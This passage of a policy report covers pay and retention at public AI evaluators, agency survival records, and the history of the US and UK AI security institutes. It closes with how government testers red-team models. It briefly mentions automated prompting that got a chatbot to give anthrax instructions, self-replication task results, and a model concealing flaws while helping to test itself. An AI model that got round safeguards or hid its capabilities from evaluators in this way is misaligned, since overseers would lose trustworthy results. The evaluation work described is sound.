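The contract cannot bind GAO, the Inspector General or Congress, which decide for themselves what to investigate. But the sponsor can reduce the repetition by keeping one calendar of inspections, sharing the results among inspectors, and sending all requests for data through one person, as the Office of Science does for its ten laboratories. It should also require the laboratory to record the hours and money each inspection takes. The DOE laboratories had complained about inspections for decades, but most could not give the commission these figures.

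## Workforce data: whether public laboratories can hire and keep scarce specialists

A contract can let an AI laboratory set its own salaries, but the laboratory would still need the money to pay them. AI companies pay several times what a federal scientist can earn, and public bodies are unlikely to match that pay for senior researchers. Some people will accept less because they care more about other things, but a public body should expect many of them to leave within a few years.

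### Pay in government, laboratories and companies

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with supplements for expensive places. In 2026 the supplements range from 17% to 46% of basic salary, according to *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (Office of Personnel Management [OPM], 2026), but salary and supplement together cannot exceed $197,200. Agencies can use a separate scale for senior scientists. Its maximum is $228,000, or $209,600 if OPM has not certified the agency's appraisal system, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, by OPM's director (Kupor, 2025).

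CAISI recruits within these limits. In February 2026 it advertised for a scientist to study how AI systems perform in businesses and federal agencies, at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to a copy of NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). In the official notice, NIST used direct-hire authority, which agencies can invoke when they have a "severe shortage of candidates". This authority speeds up hiring but does not raise the salary.

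The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, counting bonuses and shares, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. FAS advocates a laboratory exempt from the cap, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. But reporting from Britain suggests that the estimate is plausible. Many employees of the UK AI Security Institute turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000.

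| | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI research scientist, advertised February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Salary |
| Most federal staff, maximum | $197,200 | Salary (bonuses can take the total to $253,100) |
| Senior federal scientists, maximum | $228,000 | Salary (bonuses can take the total to $292,300) |
| UK AI Security Institute, maximum below senior leaders | About $195,000 | Pay |
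| New PhD at an AI company | Often about $394,000 | Salary, bonuses and shares |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | About $986,000 or more | Salary, bonuses and shares |

(The last two rows apply the FAS multiples to the 2026 cap.)

The British pay cap is almost the same as the American one, yet the institute has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A cap at this level evidently makes recruiting hard but not impossible.

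The national laboratories have no common pay scale because each operating contractor sets its own. Glenn Lockwood, a data storage specialist, worked from 2015 to 2022 at NERSC, DOE's supercomputing center at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and then moved to Microsoft. In *Life and leaving NERSC* (2022), Lockwood judged that NERSC salaries were comparable to base salaries at the big technology companies and about twice what a typical US university paid for the same job. But the laboratories cannot offer shares or large bonuses, which make up most of a senior person's pay at a technology company. Lockwood wrote this six months before ChatGPT appeared, so the gap for machine-learning specialists is probably wider now.

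Shares also make people reluctant to leave. Two years after the move, Lockwood (2024) explained in *How has life after leaving the Labs been going?* that the company awards shares every year but hands them over gradually, often over several years, and that employees who leave lose the shares they have not yet received. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer is awarded $200,000 of shares each January, that each award is handed over evenly across five years, and that the share price stays flat. After three years the engineer has received $240,000 and would lose $360,000 by leaving. If the price had doubled, the loss would be $720,000. A public body will therefore find it easiest to recruit people who have not yet built up such a balance, or who are rich enough not to mind losing it.

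### What $10 million a year buys

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI, as the center is now called, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The next table shows how many researchers CAISSI could pay if it spent the whole budget on salaries, and how many if it spent half on salaries and the rest on benefits, computing, support staff and offices.

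| Pay of each researcher | All $10 million | Half |
|---|---|---|
| $159,500 (middle of CAISI's advertised range) | 62 | 31 |
| $197,200 (cap for most federal staff) | 50 | 25 |
| $394,400 (new PhD at an AI company) | 25 | 12 |
| $986,000 (senior researcher at an AI company) | 10 | 5 |

With half its budget, CAISSI could employ 25 researchers at the federal pay cap. At company salaries, the same money would pay for two senior researchers and seven new PhDs. Nine excellent people might well find more than 25 ordinary ones would, but they would struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models at once.

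Salaries may take less than half of an institute's budget. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, if ABC News has the ratio right. Even if all of its 100 or so employees earned the £145,000 maximum, their pay would take only about a quarter of that. If CAISSI also spent a quarter of its budget on salaries, it could afford 12 researchers at the federal cap, or two senior researchers at company rates.

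A larger budget would let CAISI hire more people but not pay them company salaries, because the law limits individual pay. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal to enlarge CAISI, would give it 80 to 150 technical staff and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. The proposal suggests using the senior scientists' pay scale and retention bonuses. If all 150 staff earned $228,000, their salaries would cost $34 million a year. At $986,000 each, they would cost $148 million, nearly all of the larger budget.

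A public institution that builds AI models would need far more people than one that only evaluates them. In 2024, when DOE was planning an earlier AI program called FASST, Rick Stevens of Argonne said it would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff" to develop and evaluate models, according to SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association. Paying 2,000 people what AI companies pay new PhDs would cost about $790 million a year, or about 3% of what the 17 laboratories spend. Funding these positions is therefore possible, but finding people to fill them may be harder. DOE's *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the department asked the public how to mobilize talent for the Genesis Mission, including how community colleges could contribute. Those colleges can supply beginners, but not the experienced researchers who would have to lead them.

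### Who leaves the laboratories

The weapons laboratories have recently been good at hiring. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told the American Institute of Physics that his laboratory had added a net 5,000 staff in five years. By then he was more worried about keeping and training people, and about where they would live. Directors, including James Peery of Sandia, said attrition had returned to its historical rate.

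Peery said in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) that Sandia's pay was getting closer to the market's, but that a disproportionate number of people were still leaving between their third and seventh years. By then, a laboratory has paid for most of their training and is beginning to benefit from it. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said that NNSA had helped the laboratory offer recruits a better package, but also that the Californian technology market was cooler than a year earlier. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from weaker competition, which a laboratory cannot count on.

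A normal overall attrition rate could hide a serious loss of AI staff. If a laboratory of 10,000 people had 200 machine-learning specialists and 80 of them left in one year, it would lose 40% of those specialists, but its overall attrition would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Unlike weapons designers, who have few other places to use what they know, machine-learning specialists can be useful to a company within weeks. To show whether it can keep AI staff, a laboratory would need to publish their departures separately.

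The supercomputing centers are a closer comparison, because the skills needed to run a scientific supercomputer are also useful for running the machines that train AI models. The evidence is mostly individual cases, which show that people move to cloud companies but not how often. DatacenterDynamics' *NERSC's Glenn Lockwood joins Microsoft* reports Lockwood's move and mentions that Microsoft also hired Dan Ernst, who had co-led a government-backed development program at the supercomputer maker Cray. In *ISC’24 recap* (2024), Lockwood objected that a speech by the Berkeley computer scientist Kathy Yelick treated cloud companies as outsiders when many of the people there were Yelick's former coworkers. A center like NERSC has only about 70 people, by Lockwood's account, and losing a handful could leave it without anyone who fully understands part of the machine.

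### Lockwood's account

Lockwood says money was not the reason for leaving NERSC. In 2022 Lockwood expected that the laboratories would not be able to keep building larger machines, because each one needed more electricity, and thought cloud companies were already ahead in the technologies that would matter next. Lockwood preferred to leave and catch up on those technologies rather than stay and try to steer DOE's computing program, however long that took.

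Microsoft made decisions much faster than DOE. One executive could approve a project that would have gone through months or years of reviews and presentations at DOE. Microsoft also checked more closely whether work was useful. At a laboratory, Lockwood wrote, nothing very bad happens if a research grant produces software nobody uses. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, warned that this difference would make partnerships awkward. Laboratory researchers advance by publishing papers and winning grants, while company engineers advance by shipping products. An engineer with a customer's deadline therefore has little reason to help a scientist finish a paper.

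Lockwood also missed some things about the laboratory, including publishing, speaking in public, and being able to close the office door and concentrate for a day. In 2025 Lockwood left Microsoft too, giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars in shares and taking a six-figure cut in base pay for more suitable work, according to *Lessons learned from three years in cloud supercomputing* (2025).

This is one person's experience, and someone who has earned Microsoft pay for three years can worry less about money. Still, higher pay would not have kept Lockwood at NERSC in 2022 and did not keep Lockwood at Microsoft in 2025. The repetitive reviews and slow approvals that the commissions on DOE criticized may therefore make the laboratories lose good people as well as time.

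In rough notes on the government's role in AI, Lockwood suggests two ways the laboratories could respond. They could "give up" and plan for constant turnover, as they already do with the temporary postdoctoral posts attached to each big new supercomputer, or they could make public jobs more attractive with sabbaticals and joint appointments. Lockwood doubts that better working hours would help, because highly motivated people overwork wherever they are and many technology companies offer reasonable hours anyway.

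### What laboratories offer instead of money

Freedom to publish is perhaps the best thing a public research laboratory can offer specialists. FAS observes that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs at drastically lower salaries because companies limited what they could study and publish. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, so scientists who go there may now accept government pay and still face the secrecy they would at a company. The British institute publishes, but it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies.

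Secret work attracts some people because they could not do it anywhere else. No company, for example, will let a physicist design a nuclear weapon. A public institute that evaluates AI can offer similarly rare work if companies let it examine models before release. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government organization outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking ability. A young researcher who wants to break into the newest models might accept a much lower salary for this kind of access.

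Unique machines are a weaker attraction than they used to be. Lockwood arrived at NERSC knowing little about storage, and within about four years he was overseeing a 35-petabyte all-flash file system, the first of its kind in the world. A laboratory can still give young engineers that much responsibility. But companies now own the largest machines for training AI, and someone who mainly wants to use one will probably join a company.

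Job security depends on the budget. In 2022 Lockwood praised NERSC's stable funding, which had left time to become an expert instead of chasing grants. In later notes, Lockwood called the government "flaky" and said that budget swings of 8% hurt retention. The administration has proposed halving the funding of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which might hurt retention there even more.

Laboratory leaders also value LDRD, the roughly 4% of spending that goes to research their staff propose, as a way to recruit and keep people. They often defend it by counting the papers, patents and postdoctoral researchers it pays for. These counts are poor evidence about retention, though they can look impressive for such a small share of spending.

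LDRD naturally accounts for a large share of publications because it pays for research, while much of the remaining budget pays for guards, maintenance and engineering, which rarely lead to papers. Postdoctoral researchers are on temporary contracts, and many of those who later become permanent staff might have done so with other funding. Laboratory leaders may also give LDRD money to the scientists they most want to keep. If those scientists stay, it could be because of the project or because the laboratory was already treating them well.

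A better test would compare scientists whose proposals narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so if noticeably more of the winners still worked at the laboratory five years later, LDRD probably helped keep them there. The laboratories choose among thousands of proposals, so they should be able to run this comparison. An AI institution could build it into its own version of the program from the start.

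### Remedies and conflicts of interest

FAS recommends employing researchers through a contractor, in an FFRDC, which it says could recruit from the same pools as industry. The laboratories' experience partly supports this. A contractor can pay above the federal cap, and NERSC came close to matching companies' basic salaries, but a contractor cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. Better-paid contractors can also draw the best scientists away from the government, as the Bell Report described in 1962. An FFRDC's researchers might earn twice as much as the officials who judge their work, and some of those officials would presumably apply for jobs there.

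A public laboratory can hire specialists for short terms instead of trying to close the pay gap. Some employees of the British institute call their time there a "tour of duty", after which they can return to better-paid work. The disadvantage is turnover. If a body of 24 researchers hires them for two years each, it must replace 12 a year, and half its staff are always in their first year. With six-year terms, it replaces four a year, and only a sixth are new. Six years is probably better for a body that needs staff who remember how earlier models behaved, though fewer people would agree to stay that long. A laboratory could also offer entrepreneurial leave, which lets staff leave to start a company and come back later. FAS suggests this for the DOE laboratories because early-career staff often want to try jobs elsewhere.

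Joint appointments and sabbaticals bring in people who would never resign from their present jobs. A professor could test AI models two days a week and keep a university post, with little risk of a conflict of interest if they neither consult for AI companies nor rely on them for research money. The risk is greater with a company researcher on sabbatical. They can afford to take the position because their company shares keep vesting, but those shares also give them a personal interest in the company whose models they may be testing.

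People who resign from a company may still own part of it. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the post, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. Shares worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation could have grown to as much as $22 million, before dilution from later share issues. A public body that requires people to sell their shares will lose some candidates, but letting them keep the shares gives the public good reason to doubt its findings.

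Barring staff from work on companies whose shares they own is a milder rule than making them sell the shares, and it may be enough at a large laboratory. At an evaluator with 25 researchers and only a few important companies to test, it could exclude the people who know a model best. It also would not stop a shareholder from judging a rival company more harshly. Selling the shares is safer for anyone who tests models or decides what to publish, but people doing general research could reasonably follow the milder rule.

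Staff also move from public institutions to AI companies. A tester who hopes to earn five times as much at an AI company next year has a reason not to annoy it. A reasonable counterargument is that breaking a company's safeguards may be the best way to impress it, and a tester who finds nothing has little to show. That argument applies more to finding flaws than to deciding to publish them, because a company might gladly hire the person who found a flaw but be less willing to hire the person who insisted on announcing it.

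Federal rules do little to stop testers from leaving for companies whose models they have tested. According to Kupor's memo, officials with basic pay of $197,220 or more face certain restrictions after leaving. Pay for most federal staff is capped at $197,200, so even the best-paid ordinary tester earns $20 too little to be covered. An evaluator could require departing staff to wait six months or a year before joining any company whose models they had tested, and could pay them in the meantime. If five of 25 researchers left each year, paying them at the federal cap for six months would cost $493,000. A full year would cost $986,000, about as much as one senior researcher at an AI company. Six months seems reasonable for an institution with a $10 million budget, though a year might cost too much.

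### Whether AI tools reduce the number of experts needed

AI tools already do some of the testing. At the British institute, four experts used their own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need. Testers can use the same abilities to look for weaknesses. A small team can now try far more attacks than people could type by hand, so the 25 researchers that CAISSI might afford could do much more than 25 researchers could have done in 2023.

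But the amount to test is growing too. Companies are releasing more models, and many of these act as agents, which can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot that only answers questions. The companies also have the same tools and much more computing power to run them. An evaluator that replaces people with AI will need to spend part of the savings on computing power.

The best tools may also come from the companies that the evaluators are testing. A model that helps to assess itself or a related model may miss flaws that the two share, and a model that conceals something might do so both when it is tested and when it helps with the testing. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using several companies' models and checking a sample of the results themselves. They would still need people who understand the methods well enough to notice when all the tools are wrong.

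AI tools will probably save the most work on routine testing, which junior staff can do. Inventing new tests and deciding whether to believe a result still require senior researchers, whom a public body finds hardest to afford. An evaluator might therefore do better to hire fewer people and pay each of them more. A contractor could do this, but an agency bound by the General Schedule cannot.

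## Survival records: which government technical bodies outlast an administration

Good staff are of little use to the public if the next president dismisses them or the next Congress stops paying them. Political scientists who have counted agency closures find that federal agencies do close, contrary to a common assumption. But these counts only record whether an agency still exists, and a technical body can survive while losing the money, people or freedom to publish that made it useful.

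### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman concluded that most government organizations very nearly are. Of the 175 agencies he identified as existing in 1923, only 27 (15%) had disappeared by 1973, or about 0.3% a year.

Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between them. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) avoided this problem by following every administrative agency listed in the official *United States Government Manual* that was created in 1946 or later. The government had ended 251 of these 426 agencies by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%. On average, about 4% of the agencies ended each year, roughly 12 times Kaufman's rate.

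Kaufman and Lewis also studied different kinds of agency. Kaufman's agencies had already survived their early years by 1923, and all belonged to executive departments, which may have protected them. Lewis's rate is probably the better guide for a new institution.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it outright or changed its name, location and functions together, but not if it changed only the name. When an agency ended, its work usually continued somewhere else. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to end three science agencies in the Interior Department. They abolished the Bureau of Mines, eliminating its staff and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its people and duties moved to the Geological Survey, the third target, which survived. Lewis's total counts each of the two endings once, though the first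 was much worse for the scientists.

Lewis left out research institutions, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and offices too small for the directory. The figures therefore do not cover the national laboratories, and CAISI might have been too small to qualify. The figures are more useful for showing which political changes endanger an agency.

### Elections and legal protection

To measure those dangers, Lewis estimated each agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has lasted that long:

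*h(t) = q(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)*

Here *q(t)* is the baseline risk for an agency of age *t*. Each *x* is 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a condition with coefficient *β* multiplies the risk by exp(*β*). The last column of the table gives exp(*β*) for Lewis's main estimates.

| Condition | *β* | Yearly risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The president's party has changed since the agency began | 0.52 | 1.7 |
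| The House majority has changed since the agency began | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| The agency was meant to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |

The estimated effect of a new House majority is uncertain, and it mattered mainly when the White House had changed hands too. An agency's risk of termination more than tripled when control of both branches passed from one party to the other. Lewis's explanation is that opponents who fail to block an agency's creation try again when they have the votes.

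CAISSI began in 2023 under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. In January 2025 a Republican president took office with his party in control of Congress, which on these estimates would multiply CAISSI's yearly risk of termination by about 3.3. CAISSI also had no statutory basis. The risk may now fall, because FedScoop expects in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) that the Democrat Zoe Lofgren will take over the House Science Committee, which would mean a Democratic House and divided government again. But Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the risk peaks about five years after an agency's creation, which for CAISSI would be around November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

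*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines ways Congress can protect an agency from the president beyond passing a founding statute. Congress can give the agency's leaders fixed terms, require a mix of parties on its board, or exempt its budget request from review by the White House budget office. Its model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so the median lifetime is the exponential of a sum of coefficients. For an agency with no special features, the sum is 2.26 and the median is exp(2.26), or 9.6 years. A founding statute adds 0.49 to the sum, which raises the median to 15.6 years.

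| Design | Sum of coefficients | Median lifetime, years |
|---|---|---|
| Agency created by the executive branch, no protections | 2.26 | 10 |
| Agency created by statute | 2.75 | 16 |
| The same, with a fixed term for its head | 3.18 | 24 |
| Statutory commission with fixed terms and a mix of parties | 3.65 | 38 |
| Statutory regulator with a fixed term for its head | 4.12 | 62 |

The last figure is longer than the 52 years of data behind it, so nobody should take it literally. The fixed-term estimate is also fairly uncertain. But the regulators' advantage fits the history of the weapons laboratories, which lasted partly because the government needed their judgement.

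These estimates do not prove that legal protection makes agencies last longer, because Congress may protect agencies it already likes, which would have lasted anyway. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for the type of work each agency did and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when it began, but had no measure of how many outside supporters each agency had.

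### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95

The Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote the 1993 report on the weapons laboratories, had nearly every protection in the model. Congress created it by statute to give members technical advice. Its director had a six-year term, its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and its budget request bypassed the White House. It lasted 23 years, although the calculation used for the last table would give it a median lifetime of more than 150.

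The Office of Technology Assessment had protections against presidents, but it worked for Congress. After the 1994 election, the new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending before cutting anyone else's, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Some Republicans had also distrusted it since its skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program. Others complained that its studies took too long to be useful in a debate. Congress gave it only enough money to close, and its staff of about 200 left in September 1995.

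Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists legally. Its closure is consistent with Lewis's theory that insulated agencies last because their work tends to stay close to what Congress wants. A statute makes an agency harder for a president to abolish, but it gives much less protection against Congress, which can leave the agency out of the budget.

### The Bureau of Standards and the battery additive

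In 1953 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, nearly lost its director, Allen Astin, over a product test. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out batteries. The Bureau tested it and found it did no good. But Ritchie had supporters in the Senate and customers who were satisfied with the powder, and the incoming Republican administration was sympathetic to small businesses. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored the judgement of the marketplace. In March he forced Astin to resign.

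Scientists across the country protested, and hundreds of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. Weeks let Astin stay while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, then made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the committee endorsed the Bureau's work and agreed that AD-X2 was useless. Astin remained director until 1969.

The Bureau kept its independence but became much smaller. Later in 1953 the Defense Department took over most of its weapons research and about 2,000 of its employees, partly because military work had greatly expanded the Bureau during the war. A count of surviving agencies would not show this reduction.

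The case is an unusually close precedent for CAISI, which belongs to the same agency and answers to the same department. Astin won partly because other scientists could check the work, since anyone could buy the powder and a battery. An AI evaluator may be testing a model that no outsider can obtain, under an agreement with the company that made it. If a secretary dismissed the evaluator's director over a result, an academy committee could help only if it got the same access to the model and could see the evaluator's data.

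### Federal staff and contractors' staff in 2025

On February 13, 2025, the Department of Energy began dismissing probationary employees, usually people in their first year or two in a job. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 of them worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which had only about 2,000 federal employees. The department said the number dismissed there was under 50. The NNSA's office at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, was among the hardest hit.

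Officials reversed all but 28 of the dismissals within days. They had trouble notifying the employees, who had already lost access to their work email. Staff at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia kept their jobs because contractors employ them and the order applied to civil servants.

The contractor model can protect a laboratory's staff from a purge, an advantage that people arguing about pay tend to overlook. But it does not protect the officials who supervise the contractors. An AI laboratory run by a contractor could keep all its staff while the agency overseeing it lost everyone competent to read its reports.

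Contractor management does not protect laboratory staff from budget cuts either. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also run by a contractor, laid off 114 people, about 3% of its staff, and cited new federal directives and budget changes. In December DOE renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies, and the removal of renewable energy from the title was a sign of how little the administration valued that mission. A proposal to halve the laboratory's funding followed in 2026. So far it has kept most of its staff.

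### CAISSI from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department under President Joe Biden announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. According to *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page, it started with a budget of $10 million, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. No law had created the institute, so the next administration could change it without asking Congress.

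Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. In June, in NIST's words, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" the institute as CAISI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, says this change was more than cosmetic because it moved the emphasis away from safety. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, looks cosmetic because NIST's current list of the center's tasks is essentially the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

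The center's leadership has been much less stable than its list of tasks. ABC News reports that it got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November. Three people had led the center in about four months, and it would be hard for any of them to plan a year of research or persuade a company that an agreement would still mean the same thing next year.

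In June 2026 administration officials also told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, which lets companies voluntarily show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before a wider release. The center could still test models and share the results with other agencies. The *Journal*'s sources named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who gave the instruction. They also said some people in the administration thought the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

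Security may have been a respectable reason for a pause. The instruction came amid concern that new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on such abilities could itself help an attacker. That risk would justify withholding some details, or delaying a report until a company had fixed a problem, but it does not explain a general stop. By August, members of Congress were asking for an explanation.

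The stop was not quite total. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, and NIST released it on July 17, several weeks after the instruction. It covers a Chinese model that anyone can download, so publishing it was unlikely to upset an American company. The center also still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments on one draft until February 22, 2027. A reader of the center's website could easily think little had changed and not notice missing reports on the newest American models, which the public cannot get from a rival government agency.

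The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross as White House cyber director in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). The new director could lift the pause, and later reimpose it, as informally as Cairncross helped impose it.

### Reporting to the White House

On November 8, 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

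Other people told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because a small office three levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore and the center has competitors for the President's attention. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy and dealing with industry. If the center has no direct access to the White House, that group may take over the subject.

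The weapons laboratories' directors also report to the President, but the law bars officials from altering their yearly letters. Under an informal arrangement without that safeguard, officials can influence a finding before anyone else knows it exists, and no record remains if they do. By November, the promised benefits had not arrived and the center still had $10 million and no permanent head, though the arrangement was too new to judge fairly.

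### The British institute after a change of government

A Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in the same month that its American counterpart began. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Ian Hogarth, who had led the effort since 2023, remained its chair.

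The British institute seems to have survived because Labour wanted it too, and because ministers of both parties thought it gave Britain some influence over a technology that mostly comes from other countries. It had no founding statute to protect it, and a British government with a majority could have closed it more easily than an American president can close most agencies. Political support of this kind is valuable but can disappear, and one friendly handover is a weak test of whether the institute would survive a government that had campaigned against it.

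The table separates the things that a technical body can lose.

| Body | Name | Money and staff | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards, after 1953 | Kept until 1988 | Lost weapons work and about 2,000 people | Director returned after outside review | Continued |
| Office of Technology Assessment, after 1995 | Still in the law | None | None | Ended |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies, 2025–26 | Changed | 114 layoffs in 2025, 52% cut proposed for 2027 | Still under a contractor | Continues |
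| CAISSI, 2025–26 | Changed twice | Still about $10 million a year | No permanent head, informal reporting to the White House | Reports on models mostly stopped |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2024–26 | Changed once | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Same chair under both parties | Continues |

Whether a body keeps its name is a poor guide to whether the rest of it survives. The British institute kept nearly everything else when it changed its name, and the Office of Technology Assessment now exists only in name. CAISI's steady $10 million budget is weaker evidence of survival than it appears, because the money buys less each year and there are many more models to test than in 2024.

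### The bill to put the center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center by statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

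Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. The center's funding and hiring limit, which matter more to its work than its name does, therefore remain unsettled.

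The bill has not become law. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote suggests that they would have a good chance in committee under either party, although voting for a bill whose hardest questions have been postponed commits members to fairly little.

Lewis's estimates suggest that a statute would be worth having. A fixed term for the director might also have prevented some of the 2026 turnover, if the law had allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. But neither would have stopped the instruction to pause publication. To prevent that, the center would need a legal duty to publish, with deadlines like those the laboratory directors have.

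Funding would still be uncertain, because an authorization only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately each year. Some agencies avoid that yearly vote by charging fees. An AI evaluator could charge companies for each test, which would protect it from Congress as well as from the president. The law would have to set the fees and make them compulsory, because a company that could refuse to pay could punish the evaluator for an unwelcome result.

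## Government AI evaluators at work

CAISSI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have been testing AI models long enough for their results to show how much a government body can learn about a product it did not make, and how much it depends on the maker's cooperation. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. CAISSI has published less, and its recent reports on particular models mostly concern Chinese ones.

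### From access to report

Evaluators first need access to the model, preferably before release. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, evaluators need the company's consent. They also want a version with some safeguards switched off, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

Next they choose which dangers to look for. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, models that might evade human control, and models' influence on people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the main kinds of test. In the simplest, a computer gives the model a long list of questions or hacking puzzles and marks the answers. In a longer task, the model might have to write a complete plan for a laboratory experiment. For an agent task, staff put the model in a simulated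 setting, such as a company's computer network, and let it work by itself.

Some tests also need human volunteers. In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. Governments want to know whether the model would help someone who could not manage alone, and this kind of study comes closest to measuring that.

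Other specialists act as hostile users, trying to get forbidden answers out of the model and recording how long it takes. AISI then tells the company what they found. Xander Davies, who leads one of these teams, says in The Star's article that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Findings also go to British security agencies. Before the trends report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

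### What the British tests found

The trends report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task. The table compares the best models of different years.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
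| Simplified steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved (summer 2025) |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% worse (2022) | 60% better (2025) |

These figures are about a year old, and progress has since accelerated. In the trends report, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI said it was doubling "every few months".

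The human experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%, which is less extreme than "60% better" sounds. But the model could not simply have memorized the answers, because the questions were open-ended and AISI had kept them private.

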